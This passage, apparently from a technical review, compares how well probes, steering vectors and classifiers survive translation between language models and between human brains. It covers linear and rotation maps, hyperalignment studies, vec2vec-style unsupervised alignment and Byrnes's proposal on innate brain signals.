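The matrix S multiplies the readout's component along each principal direction of the data by s/(s + λ), where s is the data's total squared variation in that direction. If λ is 10, the component keeps 99 percent of its length when s = 990, half when s = 10, and none when s = 0. Computing the score requires no labels and no data from the target, so a researcher can check it before attempting a transfer. The score tracked retention across more than 16,000 runs. A high score does not guarantee success, because the argument relies on the two models corresponding linearly on the inputs covered.

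These findings complicate the advice to fit a map on a different kind of data from the test. A map fitted on unrelated text may fail for lack of coverage even if the two networks represent the concept in the same way. Fitting it on the task's own prompts avoids this but makes the test easier. In the refusal experiment, one could instead average the target's activations for the harmful and harmless prompts and build a new refusal vector directly, so the transfer is mainly evidence that the models' mechanisms correspond, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. This limitation does not apply to correctness and sentiment, because the prompts used for fitting had no labels and the translated readouts beat anything the researchers could build from the target's unlabelled activations. The retention of 73 to 98 percent with prompts from other datasets is the safest guide to how these readouts would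 perform on new data.

Unfamiliar inputs cause similar problems outside language. The TESSERA study tested two translators at a new set of sites. The classifier was 59.7 percent accurate with a translator trained on the original locations and 78.4 percent accurate with one trained on other locations from the new set. One type of land cover made up 343 of the 509 test points, so always choosing that type would have scored 67.4 percent, better than the first translator. The average error of the translated vectors did not predict which translator would work better with the classifier.

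### Carrying concept directions by rotation

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction in a layer's activations that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. They did this by measuring how small changes to the activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they then fitted one rotation between the two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

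Adding the direction for "dog" to a model should also make "puppy" more likely and affect "carburetor" much less. Murphy and Brostow therefore compared how a rotated direction and the receiver's own direction affected 2,499 other words. The average rank correlation between their effects was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78. The rotation's correlations were therefore about 92 percent as high as the linear map's, which doesn't mean that the rotation retained 92 percent of the effect of the receiver's own direction.

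Some of the directions also transferred from text to images. Murphy and Brostow rotated directions from language models into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added the direction for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" to a photograph of a dog, the model reported an elephant. Across a set of such swaps, the rotated directions worked in 87 percent of tests, compared with 99 percent for Qwen3-VL's own directions.

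Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, which may have helped. With image classifiers that had never seen text, rotated directions from language models had only 23 percent of the effect of the classifiers' own directions. From classifiers to language models, the figure was 20 percent. Two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers' scores also applied to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was information about the general kind of object. Using the best linear maps instead of rotations raised the two effects only to 27 and 23 percent, so the restriction to rotations accounts for little of the loss.

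A rotation may work so well between language models partly because each layer has a normalization step, which rescales every activation vector to a standard length. The first section showed that a layer's activations can undergo any invertible linear change if the next layer's weights undo it. With normalization in between, the next layer can undo a rotation or an overall change of scale, but generally not a stretch along some axes, because the stretch changes different vectors' lengths by different factors. This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why separately trained models arrive at similar angles. The linear map's small advantage over the rotation seems to come from rescaling axes. When Murphy and Brostow combined the rotation with rescaling based on each model's own covariance, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77, almost matching the linear map.

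*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also found that Procrustes rotations worked best among several methods for translating steering vectors between language models. The vectors translated this way scored 5.6 points lower on the study's measure of steering faithfulness than vectors computed in the target model.

### What translation loses

A map can't supply a concept that the target network doesn't represent. Under the probe rule, the translated probe predicts the source's score from the target's activations. If those activations contain no information about the concept, the best prediction is the same number for every input, and the translated probe's weights shrink towards zero.

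Chen and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder's structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between two sizes of GPT-2. Its semantic features, such as one for food, tended to transfer either very well or badly. The models may therefore share the basics of language but differ in which specific meanings they represent, although the separation of the two kinds of feature was imperfect.

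The width of the smaller network also limits translation. A linear map out of a network with 512 units can reach at most 512 independent directions in a wider one. This matters when researchers translate many readouts at once. When Chen and colleagues moved whole sparse autoencoders from smaller models to larger ones, the unexplained variance rose from 11–21 percent to 39–52 percent, and they think the map's limited rank is part of the reason. But a single readout needs only one direction. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, a refusal vector from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model retained 101 percent of its effect in one with 70 billion parameters. A readout translated from a larger model to a smaller one is more likely to degrade, because it may rely on directions that the smaller model has no room to represent.

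A map between two networks can easily lose directions with little variance, even if both networks have them. Suppose a network has two units, with variances of 99 and 1. A map that reproduces the first unit perfectly and always predicts the average for the second explains 99 percent of the total variance, but a probe for the second unit would do no better than chance on the map's output. A milder version of this may have occurred in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026). Its probes for the importance of each step in a model's reasoning transferred better within the DeepSeek family than between families. The models might represent importance differently, but the study also suggests that its maps may have missed the directions the probes used, despite producing high cosine similarities.

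A map between two networks can fit very well without making the translated activations usable by the rest of the receiving network. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) translated activations from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model into a 410-million-parameter one while the larger model answered multi-step questions. After normalization, the map explained about 88 percent of the variance, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.97. The larger model's answers did not improve, and replacing its own activations with the translated ones made them worse. The lengths of the translated vectors were off by a factor of about 100, but correcting this did not remove the harm, so errors in direction or in the overall distribution must also have mattered.

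## How much of a readout survives translation between brains?

In brain research, the readout is usually a classifier that identifies what a person is seeing or doing from a pattern of activity. The standard test of how well it translates between brains is between-subject classification. Researchers set one person aside, map everyone's recordings into a common space, train a classifier on the other people and test it on the person they set aside. They repeat this for each person and average the accuracies.

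The result can be compared with a floor, the accuracy of the same procedure when brains are matched only by anatomy, and a ceiling, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the person's own recordings. Some studies instead measure the correlation between people's activity before and after alignment, but *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* notes that decoding is less sensitive to side effects such as smoothing.

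### Identifying moments in a film

In the film test, a classifier identifies which 15 seconds of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* a person was watching. Guntupalli and colleagues fitted maps on one half of the film and, for segments of the other half, compared one viewer's activity with the average activity of the other ten viewers. They did this separately for small discs of cortex. Chance accuracy was below 0.1 percent. Across 24 regions, average accuracy was 1.0 percent with anatomical alignment and 13.7 percent with hyperalignment. It was 10.4 percent with maps fitted to connectivity instead of responses.

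Even after hyperalignment, about six out of seven identifications were wrong. One reason is that a small disc contains only part of the brain's information about a scene. The 2011 study used 1,000 voxels from the whole ventral temporal cortex and slightly longer segments, and reached 70.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy also varies greatly between discs. In *An fMRI dataset in response to "The Grand Budapest Hotel"* (2020), it averaged 16.6 percent after hyperalignment but reached 71.2 percent in the best disc.

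Each viewer saw each segment only once, so nobody could train a classifier on that viewer's own responses to it and use its accuracy as a ceiling. Hyperalignment makes people's fine patterns far more comparable in this test, but without a ceiling we can't calculate how much of the readout survives translation.

### Objects, animals and fingers

Experiments that repeat the same few conditions do provide a ceiling. The table gives accuracies from three studies and retention relative to the person's own classifier.

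| What the classifier identified | People | Chance | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Own classifier | Retention after hyperalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of face and object | 10 | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 101% |
| Six animal species | 11 | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 98% |
| Four fingers | 17 | 25% | 46.0% | 88.8% | 94.7% | 92% |
| Three imagined actions (median result) | 10 | 33.3% | 37.1% | 52.9% | 48.3% | 131% |

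The first two rows come from the 2011 study by Haxby and colleagues and use the maps fitted to responses to the film. The translated classifiers did about as well as each person's own and made similar mistakes. Both kinds had weaknesses. For example, the translated classifier could not distinguish women's faces from men's.

The finger study, *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* (Kilmarx, Oblak and colleagues, 2021), aims in the long term to help people who can no longer move one finger at a time after a stroke. In neurofeedback, a person watches a live measure of their own brain activity and tries to bring it closer to a target pattern. A patient who can't make the movement can't supply that target, so Kilmarx and colleagues wanted to get it from healthy people.

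The 17 healthy participants pressed with one finger while keeping the other three steady. Hyperalignment raised accuracy from 46.0 percent with anatomical alignment to 88.8 percent, closing 88 percent of the gap to the person's own classifier. The share of the own classifier's above-chance accuracy that was retained rose from 30 to 92 percent. A person's own classifier still reached 94.0 percent on data warped onto the standard template, so the warping had not destroyed the information, and the poor result with anatomical alignment came from differences between people's patterns.

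However, Kilmarx and colleagues fitted the maps on presses of the same four fingers that the classifier had to distinguish. They tested how much this mattered by leaving fingers out of the alignment. The classifier still learned from other people's presses of the omitted finger, but the maps had to carry over a pattern they had not been fitted to.

With one finger left out, accuracy for that finger was 69.3 percent. With two left out, it was 56.9 percent for those two. If the ceiling is still 94.7 percent, retention is about 64 and 46 percent, respectively. With three left out, overall accuracy fell to 35.6 percent, worse than with anatomical alignment. The researchers also chose the voxels without data from the missing fingers, which may explain some of the loss. Still, the pattern resembles the coverage problem in language models.

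### Why other people's data can beat a person's own

Translation can lose information even when retention is 100 percent. A classifier trained on one person learns from few, noisy recordings, so it falls short of the best possible readout for that brain. Other people's recordings can supply much more data, and the benefit can outweigh the losses in translation. Haxby and colleagues use this to explain why translated classifiers have sometimes outperformed those trained on a person's own data.

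Suppose the ideal readout for one distinction in a person's brain is a vector of length 1. Suppose also that estimating it from the person's own noisy recordings adds a random error of length 1 at right angles to it. The estimate then has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the ideal readout.

Now suppose 20 other people each supply the same amount of data, with independent errors. Averaging their translated readouts reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.05. But translation is imperfect, so even without noise the average would have a cosine of only 0.90 with the ideal readout. The remaining noise lowers this to 0.90/√1.05, or 0.88. If the noise in the test recordings is equally strong in every direction, a readout's ability to separate two classes is proportional to this cosine. The averaged readout is therefore 24 percent better at separating the classes than the person's own, even though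 translation lost information.

Van Uden and colleagues built models that predict brain activity from words describing the scenes of a nature documentary. They trained one model on a person's own responses and others on the average responses of 17 other people, then tested them all on a part of the film not used for training. Among the best-predicted locations, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.124 for the person's own model and 0.135 for the model that used hyperalignment to translate from the other people. Both had learned from the same 45 minutes or so of film, but averaging 17 sets of responses reduced the noise in the hyperaligned model's training data.

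The model based on anatomical alignment was almost as accurate on average, at 0.120, but it was much less precise about location, a loss that average accuracy mostly doesn't reflect. Van Uden and colleagues measured this precision by how quickly each model's predictions got worse when applied to neighbouring points on the cortex. The decline was 0.045 on their scale for the person's own model, 0.040 after hyperalignment and only 0.017 after anatomical alignment.

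A better ceiling would come from giving the person's own classifier more data until it stops improving. Kilmarx and colleagues did something close to this. The person's own classifier showed no significant improvement after three of the eight runs, so 94.7 percent is probably near the true limit for that kind of classifier. The shortfall of about 8 percent in the finger study is therefore more informative than the apparently perfect transfer for faces and objects.

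### Imagined movements

*Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation* reports an even larger advantage for translated classifiers. Ten people imagined lifting, knocking or throwing with their right arm. The researchers had fitted the maps in an earlier session, when the participants watched and imagined 25 blends of these actions. The main accuracy figures are 67.1 percent after hyperalignment and 48.3 percent for the person's own classifier.

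But 67.1 percent was the best result from 2,000 orders of entering people into the algorithm. The researchers chose this order by its accuracy on the test data, which favours lucky results. The median order gave 52.9 percent. They also selected the 130 voxels for their main analysis by how well recordings from the same session could be classified using small areas of cortex, which could have inflated the accuracies further.

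The median is still higher than the accuracy of the person's own classifier. Extra data can't explain much of this difference, because the translated classifier learned from 27 activity patterns and the person's own learned from 21. The researchers suggest that people varied in how well they performed the imagery, which could have made their own recordings a poor source of training data. It is unclear how much of the decoded activity came from imagination, because each period of imagining began only four seconds after the person had watched the same action.

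Retention is a poor summary here because the person's own classifier was only 15 points above chance. Modest changes in the translated accuracy therefore move retention from 131 percent for the median order to 225 percent for the best order.

The study also tested someone whose data had not been used to build the common space, as would happen with a new patient. Accuracy fell from 67.1 to 54.6 percent. Kilmarx and colleagues found no significant drop in the same situation, and the order of the participants made almost no difference to their results. They suggest that real finger presses produce more consistent patterns than imagined actions. They also used data from 16 people to build the common space for each new person, while the imagery study used data from nine.

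### Predicting one person's face map from other people's

To find which parts of a particular person's cortex respond more to faces than to other things, researchers normally use a localizer, a scan in which the person looks at faces, bodies, scenes and objects. The resulting map shows how much more strongly each location responds to faces than to the other categories. It is much like the mean-difference directions used as probes or steering vectors in language models.

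*Predicting individual face-selective topography using naturalistic stimuli* (Jiahui, 2020) showed that a person can watch a film instead of having a localizer scan. Researchers use the film data to align that person's brain with other people's, then map the others' localizer scans into it to predict the person's own map. *Cross-movie prediction of individualized functional topography* (Jiahui, Feilong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four datasets covering 44 people, comparing each predicted map with one from the person's own localizer. Anatomical alignment gave nearly the same blurred map for everybody, whereas hyperalignment reproduced details of each person's own map. In areas that respond strongly to particular categories, the correlation between the hyperaligned and measured maps within small discs often exceeded 0.8.

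The ceiling for this test is the reliability of the localizer, which Jiahui and colleagues measured with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha estimates how strongly the person's map would correlate with a second map made from the same amount of scanning. The predictions came close to this value and sometimes exceeded it, so other people's data could be about as useful as repeating the localizer.

A prediction can exceed alpha without being perfect. Alpha estimates the correlation between two noisy maps, but a perfect prediction would contain no noise, so its correlation with the measured map would be the square root of alpha. If alpha is 0.81, a second localizer would correlate with the first at 0.81, while the true map would correlate with the first at 0.90. A predicted map with a correlation of 0.81 would correlate with the first scan as well as a second scan would, but still miss some real features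 of the person's brain.

The method does not need much data. With film from a single run of about 10 to 15 minutes, or localizer scans from only five other people, the correlation was still about 0.6 to 0.7. More film and more people raised it. Jiahui and colleagues tried using only the nine people whose connectivity most resembled the target person's in one part of the visual cortex. This worked no better than using everyone, but using the nine least similar people was worse, so a larger group apparently makes up for including some poor matches.

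### Does the choice of method matter?

Most of the gain comes from aligning people by their brain activity, and the choice of alignment method tends to matter less. Michalke (2025), in *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment*, trained classifiers to tell from brain activity whether a word was a function word, such as "the", or a content word, such as "house". Chance accuracy was 50 percent.

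| Alignment | Accuracy on a new person |
|---|---|
| Anatomical | 50.8% |
| Hyperalignment | 61.1% |
| Group independent component analysis | 63.7% |
| Canonical correlation analysis for many people | 63.8% |

The last two methods look for patterns of activity that the whole group shares. Michalke used linear regression to map the new person into the common spaces of these two methods, but used a Procrustes rotation for hyperalignment. The difference of less than three points could therefore come from the common space or from the rotation, which is a stricter map than regression.

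Using the same kind of map, Jiahui and colleagues predicted face maps consistently better by mapping each person's data directly into the target brain than by going through a common space. They attribute the difference to errors building up over two steps. As with stitching, however, direct mapping needs a separate map for every pair. The choice of area also affects performance, with separate regions outperforming searchlights in the benchmark by Bazeille and colleagues. These comparisons don't show that one method is best for every purpose, because a face map, a word classifier and a whole-brain decoder depend on different parts of the signal.

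### Image decoders for new people

Newer decoders use brain activity to retrieve the photograph a person was looking at or to generate a similar one, rather than just choosing among a few categories. Training such a decoder for one person takes many hours of scanning, so researchers want to reuse it for people with much less scan data.

*Through their eyes* (2024) applied one person's image decoder to others after anatomical alignment, hyperalignment or ridge regression. It fitted the functional maps on up to 952 photographs that all the participants had seen, about a tenth of the data available for each person. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) used 872 shared photographs to fit Procrustes and SRM maps between four people, and kept another 128 for testing. It evaluated the alignment with a frozen copy of MindEye2, a 2024 decoder that researchers can adapt to a new person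 with about an hour of scanning. This is a proper test of transfer because neither the decoder nor the maps can adjust to the test photographs.

Many other systems retrain part of the decoder for each person. *Duala* (2026) describes how MindEye2 uses ridge regression to map each person's activity into a shared space, and warns that such methods can distort the relationships between categories for a new person. *StableMind* (2026) pretrains a decoder on several people, then fine-tunes it on limited data from a new person, aiming to keep the fine-tuning stable. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) trains a linear layer for each person together with the rest of the decoder.

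High accuracy in these systems shows that people can share most of a decoder, which is useful in practice. It is weaker evidence about how much of a finished readout survives translation, because the new person's images are also used to train the system. The linear layer has the same freedom as a stitching layer trained on the task loss, so it can produce accurate results without mapping between matching patterns of activity.

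*CHORUS* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping its decoder frozen and using no labels from the new person. It works with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. For each new person, it estimates how an average member of the training group would have responded and passes this estimate to the decoder.

The amount of data a new person must supply therefore depends heavily on the readout. For the four fingers, accuracy stopped improving significantly after two runs of alignment data, or 40 trials. With fewer trials than the 100 voxels in each pattern, the data could not have determined the whole rotation, but the classifier needed only the few directions that distinguish the fingers. An image decoder depends on many more directions, which is one reason it needs hundreds of photographs.

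### Comparing these results with artificial networks

Probes translated between language models from different developers retained 81 to 91 percent of their performance in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, while the classifiers for faces and animals retained 98 to 101 percent. Retention is measured relative to the target's own probe or classifier, so the higher figures for brains don't mean that two people's brains are more alike than two language models. A researcher can train a probe on thousands of noise-free activation vectors, so a network's own probe is usually close to the best possible. A person's own classifier is often far from the best possible, and dividing by its weaker performance gives the translated classifier a higher retention.

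A probe moved between separately trained networks without a map usually performs near chance, whereas brains already roughly correspond in their anatomy. In the four experiments in the first table, classifiers retained between 25 and 62 percent of their performance with anatomical alignment alone. Some of the performance after hyperalignment therefore comes from large-scale features that were already in roughly the same place in each brain.

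Other differences make translation between brains look worse than it is. The recordings used to fit the maps are noisy, and there are often few of them for each dimension. Sadeghi and Becker could fit their maps on 12,800 passages of text, while a brain study may have an hour or two of film. A translated classifier may therefore fail because the map is poor, even if the two brains represent the information in the same way.

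Each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so a classifier can transfer well between two people whose neurons encode something differently, as long as their voxels show similar overall patterns. Information lost in the pooling is unavailable even to a person's own classifier, so its loss never lowers retention. The figures for brains therefore apply only to voxel-scale readouts, and most of the tests involve a few clearly different categories.

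A fairer comparison would put artificial networks under the same limits. Researchers could average a network's units in large groups, add noise, fit the map on a few hundred inputs and train the target's own probe on a few dozen examples. Any remaining difference in retention would be easier to attribute to the networks and brains themselves.

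## Can two systems be aligned without shared examples?

Fitted maps and anchors both require pairs of activation vectors, one from each system, that are known to come from the same input or from inputs with the same meaning. Such pairs are not always available. Two laboratories may have shown different films to different people, and someone with a database of text vectors may have neither the texts nor the model that produced the vectors. In place of pairs, researchers have tried using either the connections between brain areas or the overall shape of the cloud of activation vectors.

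### Matching brain locations by their connections

Connectivity hyperalignment uses places in the brain where ordinary hyperalignment uses moments in a film. As Haxby and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Choose a list of connection targets elsewhere in the cortex, the same list for everyone. A target can be a single location, the average activity of an area, or a principal component of an area's activity.
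2. For each person, correlate the activity over time of every voxel in the region with that of every target. This gives a matrix with one row per target and one column per voxel.
3. Run hyperalignment on these matrices, treating each row as if it were a moment in a film.

The resulting maps also apply to ordinary activation vectors. If B is a person's standardized activity in the region, with one row per time point, and T is the targets' standardized activity at the same times, the connectivity matrix is C = TᵀB/n for n time points. Replacing B with BR changes C to TᵀBR/n, which is CR. So if a second person's voxels carry the first person's signals rotated by R, their connectivity patterns differ by the same R.

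Each correlation is computed within one brain, so people don't have to watch the same film. The method also works on recordings of people at rest, making their connectivity patterns much more alike. But Haxby and colleagues cautioned that no one had yet established whether maps fitted at rest align responses to a wide variety of stimuli and tasks.

In the film test from the previous section, maps fitted to connectivity did somewhat worse than maps fitted to responses (10.4 against 13.7 percent). They did better at aligning connectivity profiles, with an average correlation between people of 0.67, compared with 0.58 for maps fitted to responses. The 10.4 percent result shows that connections can largely stand in for responses. But everyone in this comparison had watched the same film, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when people have watched different things.

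The method still needs one kind of correspondence, because target number 40 has to be the same place in every brain. Researchers first match the targets by anatomy, and can then repeat the alignment to recalculate them from the better-matched data. Two networks trained from different seeds lack this starting point because their hidden units have no anatomical positions.

### Laying one cloud of points over another

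Unsupervised alignment needs no list of shared examples. Suppose two systems have processed many inputs from the same source, but none in common. Each system has a cloud of activation vectors, and if their representational geometries agree, the two clouds have nearly the same shape. Shape alone can be enough to align them, just as a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 fits onto a rotated copy of itself in only one way, even if its corners are unlabelled.

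Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied this idea to text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to summarize whole passages. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator on a million passages from each of two models, with no passage in common. Small networks carry each model's vectors into a common space and out again. Training enforces four requirements:

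- A further network, which trains alongside the translator, should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector that enters the common space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.

For one pair of models, dropping either of the last two requirements reduced the share of correctly matched texts from 91 percent to almost zero.

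Jha and colleagues tested translation between five text models. Three are based on the same language model, BERT, and their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation, so the table covers only pairs with different origins, along with CLIP, a model trained on images and text. A match counts as correct if the translated vector is closer to the target model's vector for the same text than to any other.

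| Test | Texts to choose from | Correct matches, depending on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and encyclopedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, on text as in training | 8,192 | 0–72% |

For translations between two of the models, Granite and GTE, cosine similarity barely distinguished success from failure. Vec2vec's translations had an average similarity of 0.87 with the correct vectors and matched 95 percent of texts, while a standard matching algorithm's translations averaged 0.85 and matched almost none.

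Jha and colleagues also labeled texts by comparing each text's vector with the target model's vectors for a list of possible labels. For tweets, the nearest of 19 topics was correct for 24 to 37 percent of translated vectors, about the same as for the target models' own vectors (24 to 34 percent). For medical records, the ten nearest disease descriptions included a correct one for 9 to 36 percent of translated vectors, compared with 76 to 100 percent for the target models' own. If we count the score of untranslated vectors as chance, retention was at most about 26 percent. Few of the disease descriptions appeared in the training text, so the coverage problem that affects fitted maps may also apply here.

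Training was also unreliable. Between unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 percent accuracy within a fixed amount of training, and the main results come from the best of several runs. Someone with no pairs cannot measure this accuracy, so they need another way to recognize a good run.

### A simpler method reaches the same result

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, repeated the main experiment with the same five models and a much simpler map, close to a rotation. The method builds its own provisional pairs:

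1. Subtract each cloud's average and scale every vector to length one.
2. Group each cloud into 20 clusters and tabulate the similarities between the cluster centres. Then find the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables agree best.
3. Use the paired centres as anchors and compute every vector's relative representation. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times and join the results, so that one bad pairing does little harm.
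4. Pair each vector from the first model with the average of the 50 vectors from the second whose relative representations are closest. Fit a Procrustes rotation to these pairs.
5. Rotate the first cloud, pair its vectors with their new nearest neighbours, and fit again. Repeat this many times.

The map matched 96 to 100 percent of texts for every pair of models. It needed about 26,000 sentences from each model and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. This is good evidence that Jha and colleagues' main result does not depend on their algorithm. It also suggests that these text models differ mostly by a rotation, although the replication did not extend to medical records or CLIP.

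The translated vectors were less exact than the match rates suggest. With the averages subtracted, their mean cosine similarity with the correct vectors was only 0.49 to 0.71. A high match rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a single readout will transfer, as was also the case for the image classifiers that Saha and colleagues aligned.

### Brains that saw different pictures

In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used Dar's method to align the brain responses of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs in a scanner. Most of the photographs were different for each person, and the researchers used only these for fitting. They kept 515 photographs that everyone had seen for the final test.

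A separate encoder, trained for each person, first compressed about 85,000 voxels into 128 numbers. Each photograph had appeared up to three times, and the encoder learned to give similar vectors to scans of the same photograph and different vectors to scans of different photographs. This step uses pairs of scans, but both scans in a pair come from the same brain.

Next, they fitted ten candidate rotations for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people, starting from different random seeds. They chose among the candidates without using shared photographs. Rotating person 1's space onto person 2's and then onto person 3's should give nearly the same result as rotating it directly onto person 3's, so they selected the set of rotations that best satisfied this condition across all groups of three.

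The final step combines the pairwise rotations into one rotation per person. If Rₛ carries person s into a common space, the rotation from s to t should be RₛRₜᵀ. A large matrix containing all the pairwise rotations would then have only 128 independent dimensions, and its leading eigenvectors would give each person's Rₛ. In real data the pairwise rotations don't agree perfectly, so this step averages out some of their errors.

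The table shows how often one person's vector for a photograph was closest to another person's vector for the same photograph. Guessing would succeed 0.2 percent of the time.

| How the brains were aligned | Correct matches | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment, principal components of the recordings | 0.7% | 189 |
| Matching the 515 test vectors by their similarities alone | 46.5% | 81 |
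| Predicting the features of a pretrained vision or language model | 35–48% | 5.5–7.9 |
| Unpaired rotations, one for each pair of people | 78% | 2.7 |
| Unpaired rotations into one common space | 82% | 2.1 |
| Procrustes rotation fitted on shared photographs | 88% | 1.7 |

None of 10,000 random shufflings of the photographs' identities scored as high as the common space. Accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 percent when any one person's test results were left out, so no single participant accounts for the result. Repeating the selection among candidate rotations 100 times gave almost identical accuracy.

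The unpaired method therefore scored only about six percentage points lower than the paired one. The comparison slightly favours the unpaired method, because the paired rotations used at most 485 shared photographs, while the unpaired ones used thousands per person.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to predict one person's voxel responses from that person's vectors in the common space, then applied it unchanged to other people's vectors for the same photographs. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.350 with the first person's measured responses, which is 81 percent of the 0.431 it reached with that person's own vectors. This percentage probably understates how well the decoder transferred. The first person's vectors came from the same scans that the decoder had to predict, so they could carry over some of those scans' noise, which other people's vectors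 could not.

The shared geometry is in the encoders' output and may come partly from the encoders themselves. All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues have not separated the encoders' influence from the brains'. The researchers also had unusually good data, with many hours of scanning and repeated viewings of the photographs.

The method relies on both samples coming from the same source, rather than on paired examples. Everyone's photographs came from one large collection. If one person had seen mostly animals and another mostly kitchens, the best overlay of the two clouds might well have matched animals to kitchens.

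### When the clouds fit in more than one way

Even with ideal data, the shape of a symmetric cloud of points cannot determine the map. An equilateral triangle fits onto a rotated copy of itself in six ways, counting reflections, but only one of them matches every corner to its counterpart.

Let the rows of X be the points in one system's cloud, and let Q be an orthogonal map such that XQ has the same rows as X in a different order. If R maps the cloud onto another system's cloud, QR does so equally well, because XQR has the same rows as XR. Any score that depends only on the two clouds is the same for both maps, but they pair the inputs differently. None of the requirements in vec2vec can distinguish the two maps. Preserving dot products doesn't help, since both maps preserve them.

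Many maps can fit equally well. Ten classes whose centres are all the same distance apart can be paired between the two systems in 3,628,800 ways. A perfectly round cloud of points allows any rotation. If the spread differs along every principal axis, matching the axes in order of spread determines the map except for the direction of each axis. With 128 axes, this leaves 2¹²⁸ possible maps, and only lopsidedness in the clouds can distinguish them.

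Dar's method depends on the conjecture that the similarities between clusters are irregular enough to identify one pairing. The results suggest that this holds well enough for ordinary text and for photographs. For one pair of text models, however, the method often settled on a worse solution with 20 clusters, but rarely did with 30. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also needed several starting points because some led to poor alignments. Near-symmetries in the similarities could explain these failures, but so could the difficulty of the search, since the number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of clusters.

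Near-symmetries matter more for readouts than one would expect from the average match rate. If a map reverses an axis on which the clouds are almost symmetric, the clouds still overlap almost perfectly. But if that axis separates positive reviews from negative ones, a readout for sentiment gives the opposite answer. Comparing routes between three people may not catch the mistake, because the routes still agree if every map to and from one person contains the same reversal.

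A few known pairs can remove much of this ambiguity. For the 128 axes, a single shared input would determine every sign if measurement noise is small and the input's vector is clearly nonzero along each axis.

### A readout fixed before learning begins

In all these methods, someone can examine both systems after they have learned. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, describes a harder case in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025). He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part whose circuits the genome specifies, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part contains innate drives, such as a desire to be liked and admired.

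Suppose an acquaintance says something about politics that implies the listener is stupid. The listener's understanding of this remark is a pattern of activity in the cortex that has to trigger an innate reaction. But the listener learned all the relevant concepts after birth, so the genome cannot specify which neurons will represent them. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. He argues that it is not enough to say the brain learns the connection, because a learning process needs a signal that indicates when it is right.

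This is an extreme form of the problem of moving a readout between networks. The genome would have to supply weights that work in every brain, without a fitted map or a chance to inspect the cortex first. Anatomy might help a little. In the previous section's experiments, classifiers moved between people by anatomical alignment alone kept a quarter to three-fifths of their performance, so a circuit wired to a fixed place could perhaps detect something as broad as a face. However, those classifiers learned from other adults' brains, and the approach offers little hope for a concept like an implied insult. Byrnes also accepts that denying that the cortex learns from scratch would avoid the problem, but does not find this convincing.

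Byrnes answers that the genome supplies labels rather than a finished readout. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, also a 2026 preprint, proposes that simple detectors in the brainstem respond to raw sensory patterns, such as a face or the movement of a spider. Their signals train predictors, mainly in the striatum and amygdala, to recognize the accompanying activity in the cortex. The predictors can then respond even when nothing triggers the detector, for example when someone hears that there is a spider behind them.

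Imprinting in geese illustrates the idea. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object nearby, usually its mother. Byrnes suggests that during these hours a visual detector signals "mother" and trains a predictor on whatever the gosling is seeing, and that this training then stops permanently. Goslings also imprint on boots and boxes, so the detector can be very crude, but the predictor learns what one particular object looks like.

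Other people's feelings have no such simple appearance. Byrnes suggests that thinking about someone else being punched activates some of the same cortical patterns as being punched, so a predictor trained on one's own pain responds weakly to the other person's pain. An innate signal that another person is present would help the brainstem interpret this response as someone else's feeling. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors but considers the specific social circuits speculative.

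### Could innate signals serve as anchors?

Under Byrnes's proposal, each brain trains a new probe, so no readout moves from one brain to another. The experiments with relative representations suggest a related possibility, though this is an inference from them and not part of Byrnes's argument. An innate signal that reliably accompanies the same kind of event in every brain could mark an anchor. Each brain would store the cortical pattern present when the signal fires, and an innate circuit would compute a weighted combination of the similarities between the current pattern and the stored ones. The genome would need to specify only the weights, and each brain would supply its own anchor vectors.

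The simplest version uses two anchors, the average cortical pattern when the signal is on and the average when it is off, with coefficients of 1 and −1. If the two averages have similar lengths, this is essentially a mean-difference probe, which is also a simple form of Byrnes's predictors. The two ideas differ when there are several signals, because fixed coefficients could then define a concept that has no single detector.

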